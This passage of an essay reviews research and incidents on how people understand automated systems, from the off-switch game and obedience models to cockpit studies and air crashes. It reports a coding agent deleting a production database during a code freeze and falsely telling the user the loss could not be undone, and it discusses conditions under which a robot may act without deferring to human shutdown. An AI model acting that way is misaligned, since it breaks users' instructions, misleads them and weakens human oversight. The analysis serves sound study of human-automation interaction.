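A person demonstrating a task to a robot does not always do best by acting as if the robot weren't there, even when the robot expects them to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task with 500 random sets of preferences and found that demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot better estimates of those preferences than efficient demonstrations did.

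The theory assumes that the human knows their own preferences and how the robot will interpret each action. Its optimal solution also requires the two to coordinate their strategies perfectly in advance, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality". Later work has relaxed some of the theory's assumptions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) dropped the requirement that the human be rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) has the pair play many rounds and measures how well they do together. The choice of human model also matters in practice. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained assistants to help with a building task, and those trained with rational or nearly rational simulated humans performed worst.

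Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens if a robot is wrong about whether someone is teaching it. Suppose a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but doesn't know whether they may walk on the grass, and it sees someone take the pavement. If the person is just walking somewhere, this is weak evidence that the grass is forbidden, because they might have taken the pavement anyway. But a teacher would have crossed the grass if it were allowed, to show the robot that it was. So a robot that mistakes an ordinary walker for a teacher will become much too sure that the grass is forbidden.

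Milli and Dragan proved that a robot that wrongly takes a teacher's behaviour at face value does at least as well as a robot that wrongly expects teaching from someone who isn't teaching. They then tested both robots on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. The robot that took behaviour at face value inferred the rules slightly better even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. They suggested that simpler robots might work better if people found them easier to teach, which is a point in favour of the instrument view.

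### The off-switch game: when to let the human decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same framework to a robot that a human may want to stop. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The human knows U, but the robot has only an estimate of it.

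A rational human stops the action exactly when U is negative, so a robot that waits keeps all the good outcomes and avoids all the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. The advantage of waiting equals the expected benefit from cases in which the action is good or the expected harm from cases in which it is bad, whichever is smaller. For the folder of drafts, these are pW and (1 − p)A, so at 80% the advantage is again 0.18 hours. The off-switch game is in effect Horvitz's problem with no penalty for asking, so the agent should ask unless it is certain.

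The result depends on the question being free, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, point out. It also depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. They modelled less extreme cases with a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

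σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here E[π′] is how strongly, on average, the human's decision responds to the true value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. A robot does better to act without deferring to the human if it is very sure of its guess or the human is unreliable. Designers can't avoid this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be little use.

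Neth (2025) showed in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a small error rate in a user's answers can remove a system's incentive to wait for the user's decision. In Neth's example, an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, and treats every value to Alice between −10 and 90 as equally likely. Booking is worth 40 on average, and letting Alice decide is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of Alice's answers misrepresent what Alice wants, because of a bad line or self-deception, the assistant does better to book without asking. At 2%, it would book even if Alice said no. Neth objects that designers must now get the system's starting probabilities right, although the off-switch game was meant to spare them from specifying human preferences correctly.

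This is a good objection to any guarantee that AI systems will always defer to people. It matters less for ordinary requests, where the system is seldom so sure and can learn more by asking. In the folder example, where the system is 80% sure, asking is better than deleting as long as fewer than about one in five answers are wrong.

The user may also lack information that the assistant has. Garber and colleagues illustrate this with another file deletion. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code works on. A successful deletion has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Running code for version 1.0 on version 2.0 has a payoff of −1, but running code for version 2.0 on version 1.0 crashes the computer and has a payoff of −5.

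If the assistant always asks permission, the user's best policy is to agree on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. But in this game the assistant can only ask for permission, and a request for approval is worth much more when it includes what the user needs to know to judge it. If the assistant could also say which version the code was for, the user could approve exactly the right cases, for an average of 2.

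### When inference beats obedience, and when it doesn't

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a robot that a human orders to take one of several actions in each round. The robot can carry out that action or a different one. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights. The human tends to order the best action but sometimes orders a worse one, more often when the alternatives are nearly as good. An obedient robot does whatever the human orders. An inferring robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated value.

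The obedient robot carries out even mistaken orders, while the inferring robot can compare an order with many earlier ones. If a user has told an agent to keep every contract for a year and now tells it to delete one, the new order may well be a mistake. Milli and colleagues proved that the best inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the human never errs. The inferring robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying. When the human makes more mistakes, its eventual advantage is larger but takes longer to appear, because the orders are weaker evidence of what the human wants.

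All this assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the human. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues removed from the robot's model some of the features the human cared about. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Suppose an agent considers only the age and size of files, while the user also cares whether they are legally binding. The user's orders to keep large old contracts make no sense in terms of age and size, so the agent treats them as mistakes and overrules them, when it could have learned from them what its model was missing. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot disobeyed less than it would have with the correct features, but it still did better than the obedient one.

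Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for the robot to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its inference method, given each order alone, would have recommended the same action. With a suitable method, the two should nearly always match, so frequent disagreement suggests that a feature is missing, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. The inference method picks the weights that make the human's orders most likely, and it led to the same actions even when the robot misjudged how error-prone the human was. The theoretically optimal robot was not robust to this mistake. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

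Every order in this model specifies a single action. "Clear out the old files" could mean several, so an agent has to choose an interpretation before it can obey. The result therefore supports caution about overriding what a user has clearly said, but it applies less to filling in what they left out.

### The cost of being hard to predict

These models mostly measure how well the task turns out. They leave out the drawback Shneiderman stressed, that the user can't tell beforehand what the system will do. An agent that infers what the user wants may make fewer mistakes than one that follows a fixed rule, but its mistakes could be anywhere, so the user has to check everything.

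Horvitz's rule can also account for the time a user spends checking the agent's work. Suppose the user spends 0.05 hours, or three minutes, reviewing each deletion the agent made without asking, whether or not it was right. With the original figures, the threshold for acting over waiting rises from 0.75 to about 0.79, and the threshold for acting over asking rises from 0.89 to 0.94. If checking takes as long as answering a question, asking is always better than acting. This is only an illustration, and it ignores a benefit of checking, since a user who notices a mistake early may lose less from it.

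This drawback does not appear in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, because the human in the game can predict the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that both players know the robot's starting probabilities, so either can calculate what the robot will conclude from the human's actions. Nobody can do this calculation for a language model, and watching the model for longer may not be enough to predict it either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that what an AI system does in familiar situations may not determine what it will do in new ones, because different internal models of the world can produce the same behaviour.

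Designers of adaptive interfaces have known about the problem for some time. Gajos and colleagues were already treating predictability as a criterion for such interfaces in 2008, according to *Robust and continuous machine learning of usage habits to adapt digital interfaces* (2025). Formal models have been slower to include it. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) criticizes models like Horvitz's for treating the human as "a recipient, not a partner" and leaving out what users infer from the system's actions and do as a result. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) notes that users spend effort answering questions, teaching a robot and supervising one they don't trust, and that existing work models only some of this effort.

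The assistant in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) accounts for how hard its proposals will be for the user to evaluate. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026), the human operator may have a mistaken model of the robot, and the robot must adapt to what the operator actually does. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) is instead about the human's decision, in which a person must choose whether to delegate while unsure what the system believes and values.

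*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) comes closest to describing the choice that a user of an AI agent faces. In its model, a worker decides whether to give a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result, and each increase in checking takes more effort than the last. Small changes in the worker's or the system's ability can then make the worker switch abruptly between doing the task alone, delegating it with checks, and delegating it without checks. So when an agent becomes slightly more reliable, its user may stop checking altogether instead of checking slightly less.

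## Studies of pilots and drivers using automation

Airline pilots were supervising software that acts by itself decades before AI agents became available. On most modern airliner flights, the crew flies by hand for only a few minutes and otherwise instructs computers and checks what they do. Researchers who surveyed these pilots, watched them train and tested them in simulators found that even experienced pilots often could not predict what their aircraft would do next.

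### What a flight management system does

A flight management system is a set of linked computers that can steer an airliner along a planned route from shortly after take-off until landing. Pilots can type in a whole route, with altitudes and speeds, and the system works through these targets in order. Or they can use a panel of knobs and buttons to set a single target, such as a heading, which the system reaches and then holds. Either way, they must also choose a mode, which determines how the system reaches the target. There are at least five ways to change altitude alone. Abbreviations on the pilots' displays show which modes are active.

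A flight computer follows its entries, including those the crew has forgotten. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) collected surprises from 135 airline pilots. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000. The pilots complied but left the old cruising altitude in the computer, and the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down. By the time they worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. Other pilots had entered a lower speed for the cruise and were surprised when the aircraft sped up at the start of the descent, because the computer's separate page for the descent still held the original speed. A human colleague would probably have asked whether the change applied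 to the descent too.

In the same survey, 45% of pilots agreed that the system had modes and features they still didn't understand. The airline had sent the questionnaire to 887 pilots, and those who had run into trouble may have been more likely to reply.

### Twenty pilots on a simulated flight

Sarter and Woods then built the problems from these reports into a simulated flight. Twenty airline pilots each flew for about 60 minutes from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a Boeing 737-300 trainer, a stationary cockpit used for teaching the flight management system. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 for the airline and averaged about 1,000 hours' experience of computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as both co-pilot and air traffic control, while an observer took notes from behind. The flight included "probes", which were tasks, simulated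 failures, and questions asked when the pilot wasn't busy.

Some of the probes tested pilots' knowledge of what Sarter and Woods called the system's "functional structure". They meant how the system behaves in different situations, such as the order in which its modes change during take-off, rather than how it works inside. Pilots could therefore do well on these probes with a purely functional model.

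Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any trouble with routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up an approach. They did much worse in rarer situations. Just before take-off, each pilot had to explain how they would abort it at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, moves the throttles forward for take-off, and pilots cannot properly override it until 64 knots. A pilot who pulls the throttles back before then must also disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the engines' thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked about it directly, three realised they had left it out, and two said they might hold the throttles back by hand just in case. Of the four who answered correctly, one thought disconnecting was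 standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

Another probe tested whether pilots knew how to leave approach mode, in which the aircraft follows two radio beams down to the runway. Once the aircraft has locked on to both beams, pilots can leave this mode in only three ways: pressing the go-around buttons on the throttles, switching off the autopilot and both flight directors (which display steering guidance), or retuning a radio. Three pilots could name all three ways, three could name two, and seven could name none. The remaining seven suggested at least one method that worked and at least one that didn't, such as pressing the approach button again. Pilots have no time to experiment if air traffic control orders an immediate turn to avoid another aircraft.

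Later the researchers switched off the beam that guides the descent. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared, and a few pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Experience made a large difference on only three of the tasks. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods thought pilots could remain unaware of such gaps in their knowledge because they got by with a few familiar methods.

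Shneiderman remarked that pilots switch off their automatic controls, but the experienced pilots in this study often changed to a simpler form of automation instead. 13 of the 14 used the panel to join a new course at low altitude, where typing would have kept their eyes off other instruments. 11 of the 14 chose to program the computer for an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, when they had more time. They chose between direct control and delegation according to how busy they were, with no general preference for either.

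These results are good evidence that experienced pilots had gaps in their knowledge, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the gaps were. Even in a random sample, 16 out of 20 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 58% to 92%, and these pilots were volunteers from one airline. Sarter and Woods also chose situations they already knew were difficult. Nobody aborted a take-off, and a pilot who did would feel the throttles move forward, which might be enough of a reminder. But the researchers told pilots not to hurry, while a real emergency would leave them little time to think. Sarter and Woods also pointed out that a question hints at what is relevant, so the answers may make pilots look better informed than they would be without the hint.

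A later, much larger study found similar gaps. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of surprising events and asked what could have caused them. Each pilot received three of five scenarios, and 178 questionnaires were usable.

| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
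|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam it was supposed to join | It met the beam too sharply to turn in time | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | It had already begun to capture the earlier altitude and ignored the new one | 49% |
| Did not turn immediately after take-off | It holds the runway's direction up to a certain height | 48% |
| Did not follow a change of runway | The change left a gap in the route, so it kept its last heading | 29% |
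| Missed altitude limits on the way down | Its descent depended on calculations that the pilot could not see | 21% |

Neither flying experience nor experience with automation predicted who did well on the quiz. Mauro and colleagues noted that pilots found it easiest to explain the scenario in which a pilot flying by hand would have had the same difficulty. Picturing the computer as another pilot therefore helps when both face the same physical limits, but not with rules that have no equivalent in flying by hand. The written quiz lacked a real cockpit's displays, and some pilots had to explain systems they did not currently fly. However, the study did not rely on only 20 volunteers or on one observer's notes.

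### Mode errors and automation surprises

A mode error is an action that is right for one state of a system but is taken while the system is in another. Typing a password with caps lock on is an everyday example. In one aircraft that Sarter and Woods described, pilots used the same display to enter either a rate of descent or an angle of descent. The entries for 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost the same, but the first would normally bring the aircraft down much more steeply.

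Early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which changed state only when the user did something. A flight management system can also change modes by itself, either when it reaches a target or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. If a pilot selects too steep a climb and the speed drops, the system switches to a mode that protects the speed, and the rate of climb may change sharply. The surveyed pilots submitted 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. Pilots can therefore get into trouble by doing nothing, because an action that was right a minute ago may have left the aircraft in a mode they no longer want.

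An automation surprise is an event in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do what was expected. According to Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, the potential for such surprises is greatest when three conditions coincide:

- The system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand.
- The user's mental model of the system has gaps.
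- The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

The last two conditions make each other worse, because users who get little feedback have few chances to correct their model, and users with a poor model don't know which display to look at. Crews usually discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement, for instance when it flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they had less time to correct it. Most of these misunderstandings ended harmlessly, but a few contributed to accidents, including the crash of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 at San Francisco in 2013.

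Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, attribute mode confusion to inaccurate mental models. This is true but incomplete, and it could suggest that the remedy is always to train the user. A display that showed upcoming mode changes, or a system with fewer modes, would help even users whose mental models stayed the same.

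### How an opaque instrument comes to seem like a person

Woods and Sarter paraphrased pilots' remarks about their computers. Pilots asked "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?", and complained that they knew there was some way to get it to do what they wanted. This reminded Woods and Sarter of a 1995 joke by Lanir, who defined an agent as a program with an interface so obscure that the user has to think of it as "a quirky, but powerful, person".

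Under this definition, a program seems like a person because its workings are obscure, and it need not be intelligent. A pilot who cannot see which rule the computer is following may instead ask what it is trying to do. The pilot is then adopting Dennett's intentional stance towards a system that has repeatedly surprised them, but only for lack of anything better.

Some evidence suggests that pilots also instructed the computer as if it were a person. During the simulated flight, seven of the 20 pilots failed at least once to activate a mode that would take the aircraft to the target they had entered. This happened 11 times in all, and several pilots were surprised when the aircraft didn't respond. Sarter and Woods suggested that the pilots were treating the system like a human crew member, who would understand a new target as a request to go there. If so, these pilots held something like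 the interpreter view, although the system did not interpret their intentions.

However, the pilots may simply have forgotten a step, without expecting the automation to work out what they wanted. Sarter and Woods noted that the buttons for the two modes pilots most often failed to activate were on a different unit from the keyboard. Pilots still in training accounted for nine of the 11 omissions.

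Mauro and colleagues also asked pilots to rate the parts of an aircraft for reliability, predictability and ease of understanding. Hydraulic systems ranked first, followed by engines, electrical systems and navigation. The flight management system ranked below all of these, and only the human crew ranked lower. Pilots who considered the flight management system more predictable also explained the scenarios better, although this doesn't show whether understanding the system made it seem predictable or the other way round.

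Drivers can also feel that a machine does or does not understand them. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), 24 people overtook other vehicles in a simulator while the car did part of the steering. The more the car's steering conflicted with their own, the less they felt it understood them. Gentle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go had a positive effect. Both findings suggest that people can feel understood when a machine's actions fit their own, whether or not the machine estimates their intent.

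### Bainbridge's ironies and the levels of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they don't know how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator must watch a system that rarely fails, and people are bad at doing this for long periods. When the system does fail, the operator must take over using skills that have faded from lack of practice. A more reliable system makes this worse because it gives the operator less practice. The pilots Sarter and Woods studied fit this pattern, since they handled routine tasks well but had trouble with rare ones.

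Engineers often use levels of automation to describe how much a system does. A well-known 1978 scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank has ten levels. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. In between, the computer may suggest an action, carry it out if the person approves, or carry it out unless the person objects within a set time. DWIM used the last of these approaches when correcting stored programs.

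Scales of automation measure how much a person has delegated, but not whether the system follows an instruction literally or works out what the person meant. A flight management system ranks high on these scales because it can fly a route for hours without further direction, yet it descends at whatever speed is on the descent page.

Cars have their own scale of automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). At Level 2, the car controls its speed and steering, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching under certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. The definitions clearly divide responsibility between driver and car, but drivers often don't know what they are responsible for in their own cars.

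### What drivers believe about their cars

Some drivers don't know what their car can do. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 American owners of recent models that came standard with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, and lane-keeping assistance, which helps to steer. Of these owners, 17.1% wrongly believed that their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% that it lacked lane-keeping assistance. Those who were sure they had a feature, and right, had often used it or had a dealer explain it. Because every car in the sample should have had both features, the survey could not detect the more dangerous mistake of relying on a feature that isn't there. Mohammad and colleagues took the list of features from a catalogue and did not inspect the cars.

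More encouragingly, Salehi (2025) found from interviews that most people's early mental models of Tesla's Autopilot matched the system, although some misunderstood its limits in cities. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) found that drivers with better mental models also drove better. The models may not be the cause, since careful drivers may also learn more about their cars.

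Clearer displays do not always correct a driver's misunderstanding of the automation. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) had 16 drivers use a car on a public highway with Level 2 automation and a simulated Level 3, in which a hidden driver in the back controlled the car. The researchers explained both systems beforehand, and each participant used a minimal display and one that was more explicit about what the driver had to do. With both displays, participants left out necessary actions, took wrong ones and confused the modes. The researchers attributed much of this to what participants had expected before the drive. The study is good evidence that the clearer display wasn't enough, but weaker evidence that expectations were the cause, because the researchers did not vary them and the two displays may have shared a fault.

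Drivers may learn more from experiencing a system's limits. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, had 45 people make five simulated city drives each, a day or two apart, with Level 2 automation. For 22 of them, the system worked perfectly until the last drive. For the other 23, it reached a limit five times on every drive and gave them four seconds' warning to take over. Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed to respond to a speed limit sign and a construction barrier in its lane. It gave no warning, and the display still showed the system as active.

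In the group used to a perfect system, 19 of 22 drivers intervened only after passing the sign, and two crashed. In the group used to limits, 15 of 23 intervened that late, and one crashed. This group also trusted the system less and reacted faster. The researchers had thought the opposite result was possible, because drivers warned about some limits might expect a warning about every limit. The comparison is weaker than one with random assignment, because the two groups took part months apart and most participants were young men. The researchers measured trust and behaviour but did not directly ask the drivers what they thought the system would do.

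Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, studied professional safety drivers in a car whose planning software was trained on 80 hours of human driving. On a test track, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pickup area, and the driver thought the area was the cause. An added display, which gave percentages for concepts such as "Close to another vehicle", indicated that parked cars were the cause instead. When the driver moved the car away from them, it set off again. Elsewhere, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The team removed the cone, but the car still stopped there because the software had wrongly classified the scene as one with a stopped vehicle ahead.

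The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the display showed less than a 1% probability that a cyclist was there. The planner received no data about cyclists, and a separate emergency system had been applying the brakes. Like Kempton's valve theorists, anyone watching the car would have correctly predicted that it would stop, but for the wrong reason. Here, though, the wrong theory might have led a driver to rely on the planner in a situation that the emergency system couldn't handle. After seeing the display, the driver began the tests at lower speeds.

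In a follow-up, 9 experts and 30 members of the public watched recordings of these events. The display's explanations improved the mental models of 8 of the experts and 27 of the others, which is not very surprising because the explanations more or less contained the answer. People whose models improved also tended to get better at predicting what the car would do if the scene changed. A further study with 100 people found that the explanations helped them understand and predict surprising behaviour but had no clear effect when the car behaved as expected.

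### What carries over to instructions in ordinary words

All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions can easily hold when someone uses an AI agent. The agent takes many steps without further instructions, most users have only a rough idea of how it works, and they may see little of what it is doing. The cockpit studies give good reason to expect automation surprises with AI agents, but they cannot show how common the surprises will be. Pilots have far more training than most users of AI, which suggests that AI users' mental models will have larger gaps. But someone whose agent is sorting files can often stop it and check what it is doing, which a pilot close to the ground cannot do.

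When automation surprises pilots, there is also a correct explanation for what it did. An instructor can look up why the aircraft did not turn after take-off and teach the rule to the next class. The software in Kenny and colleagues' car had learned its behaviour from examples, so they had to add another network to find out why the car stopped. That network classified scenes correctly only 54% of the time on average. Language models also learn from examples, so instructors cannot rely on a complete set of rules when they train people to use them.

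The largest difference is that pilots enter numbers and press buttons, which leaves a flight management system little to interpret. Pilots get into trouble when it follows an entry they have forgotten or a rule they don't know. A system that takes instructions in ordinary words can cause the same problems, but it can also misjudge what the user wanted. Studies of flight management systems provide almost no evidence about such misjudgments.

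Sarter and Woods considered whether a cockpit computer should work out what the pilot intended and either correct a mistaken input or discuss it with the pilot. They objected that the computer would need to know the pilot's intention and the wider situation. Without that knowledge, it would have to question almost every action, often at the worst moment. They also doubted the value of requiring pilot and computer to agree on every input, because automation is supposed to reduce the crew's work. Language models can take in much more of the context than a cockpit computer could in 1993, which weakens the first objection. The second still applies to any AI agent that asks its user to approve every step.

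## Accidents and incidents: when a system did not do what its user expected

A pilot who misunderstands the autothrottle in a simulator comes to no harm, but accident reports show what the same kind of misunderstanding can lead to on a real flight. There are now incident reports about AI agents too. Together, these reports contain three kinds of failure that are easy to confuse. In the first, the user expects more protection than the system gives. In the second, the user doesn't know that the system acts on its own interpretation of events. In both cases, the user's mental model is wrong or incomplete. In the third, the system goes beyond a clear instruction, and the user may have understood the system correctly.

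### Asiana 214: expecting the autothrottle to hold the speed

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, and 49 people suffered serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence of events in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*.

Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was much too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. The set altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

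At 500 feet, the aircraft had just slowed to 137 knots, the correct speed for the approach. But it was still slowing, the engines were idling, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when it needed about 700. Under the airline's procedures, the crew should have abandoned the landing. They noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100, which was too late.

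Roger Cox, who investigated the crew's operations for the NTSB, said the automation had worked exactly as designed. Shortly after the accident, all three pilots told investigators they had believed the autothrottle should have engaged automatically and kept the selected speed. The 777's autothrottle can engage by itself, but not when it is in HOLD. FlightGlobal reported that the pilot flying, Lee Kang Kuk, was "astonished" that it had not maintained the speed.

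The NTSB's full report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), attributed the loss of speed control to Lee's "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic". Lee was still training on the 777, but the pilot supervising him was an experienced 777 captain who had the same false belief about the autothrottle. Such a belief is dangerous because pilots who think the autothrottle will prevent a low speed have less reason to keep checking the speed.

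The false belief was one of several causes. The NTSB also blamed the crew for managing the descent poorly, monitoring the speed inadequately and being slow to abandon the landing. Contributing factors included fatigue, weak supervision, and complex systems that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. Lee told investigators that he had not studied the systems well enough, according to KQED. He also thought that only the instructor had the authority to abandon the landing, a belief unrelated to the automation.

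Asiana and Boeing disagreed about how reasonable the crew's belief was. According to KQED, the airline accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that they had reasonably relied on the autothrottle and that Boeing should have designed it to maintain the speed. Boeing replied that "numerous cues" had alerted the crew to the problem, according to AIN (2014). Both companies had an interest in the answer, but they could both be right, since the belief may have been easy to form even though the crew had a speed display in front of them.

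The plane climbed because the autopilot followed the altitude set on the panel. Lee wanted to descend, and a human colleague would have known that. The pilots' belief about the autothrottle is harder to classify. They may have thought it understood what they wanted, or they may have believed in a simple rule that low speed brings more power and not known about an exception. The accident is therefore good evidence that a wrong mental model can be dangerous, but it does not show whether the instrument view or the interpreter view is more dangerous.

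### The 737 MAX: software acting on a faulty sensor

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on March 10, 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and the two crashes killed 346 people, according to NDTV.

Boeing had given the MAX new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make it handle like the previous 737. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes the Lion Air flight from the pilots' point of view. It concentrates on that flight because the crew did not know MCAS existed.

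The confusion began before MCAS activated. A sensor on the left side was misreading the angle at which the wing met the air. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake loudly, a warning that the wing is about to lose lift. Seconds later, alerts showed that the left and right computers were giving different altitudes and airspeeds. On the 737, the crew has to work out which side is wrong. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer had trouble finding it.

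The crew then retracted the flaps, the wing panels that give extra lift at low speed, as pilots normally do after take-off. They did not know that this armed MCAS, which used the false reading and began pushing the nose down. Each time it did so, the captain used a thumb switch to move the stabiliser back. After 21 activations he handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been using the switch. The first officer did not use it enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

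Pilots naturally pull back on the control column to raise the nose, but this did not stop MCAS. On the 737, pulling back normally triggers a switch under the cockpit floor that cuts off the electric motor moving the stabiliser. Boeing intended MCAS to work while the pilot was pulling back, so the company disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back would therefore stop a malfunctioning autopilot but not MCAS, and the pilot might not know which was pushing the nose down. Barshi and colleagues point out that such a system appears unpredictable to the pilot even if its designer can predict it completely.

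The explanation that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS fits only the first crash, though people sometimes apply it to both. Barshi and colleagues write that the Ethiopian crew "supposedly knew about MCAS" and had received refresher training in how to disable it. If so, knowing about the system was not enough to prevent the crash.

According to Flying, Boeing left out specific training on MCAS because it had assumed that pilots would easily recognise a malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew. The NTSB examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, which made seven recommendations and did not analyse the pilots' actions. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in the agency's announcement that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, had expected. Aerospace America reported that the NTSB wanted tests to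 include the combined effect of every alert a fault might set off, which Boeing had not originally tested.

Sumwalt described the Asiana accident as one in which a pilot expected the aircraft to do something it wasn't designed to do. With the MAX, the manufacturer also had a wrong expectation about its pilots. Designers decide what users need to know based on assumptions about those users, and these assumptions can be wrong.

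MCAS fits neither the instrument view nor the interpreter view. No pilot had told it to lower the nose, and it did not estimate what the pilots wanted, although the captain made that clear each time he moved the stabiliser back. It acted on the aircraft's state as measured by a single faulty sensor. Pilots who did not know the software existed could not allow for this.

### Replit: a deletion during a code freeze

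In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. After nine days of work, he told the agent to "freeze" the code, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent had also been instructed to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). It nevertheless deleted the app's production database, the live copy that holds real records. Fortune (2025) reported that the deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

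Lemkin's posts do not fit neatly into either view of AI. "I understand Replit is a tool, with flaws like every tool," he wrote in a post quoted by The Stack. He then asked how anyone could use it if it "ignores all orders", a strange complaint to make about a tool. He also knew before the deletion that the agent was unreliable. In another post, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he recalled being excited to get back to work that morning "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes".

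Lemkin's instruction was clear, but he arguably still expected too much protection from it. The word "freeze" suggests a lock, but if he imposed it simply by telling the agent, it worked only as long as the agent complied. He may also have underestimated how much damage the next violation could do. Giving a clear instruction to an unreliable agent may be risky, but it does not mean the user has misunderstood the instruction.

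Lemkin did seem to believe one false claim from the agent, that he could not reverse the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that returned the whole project, including the database, to an earlier checkpoint. The data turned out to be recoverable, but an undo feature protects only users who know they have it.

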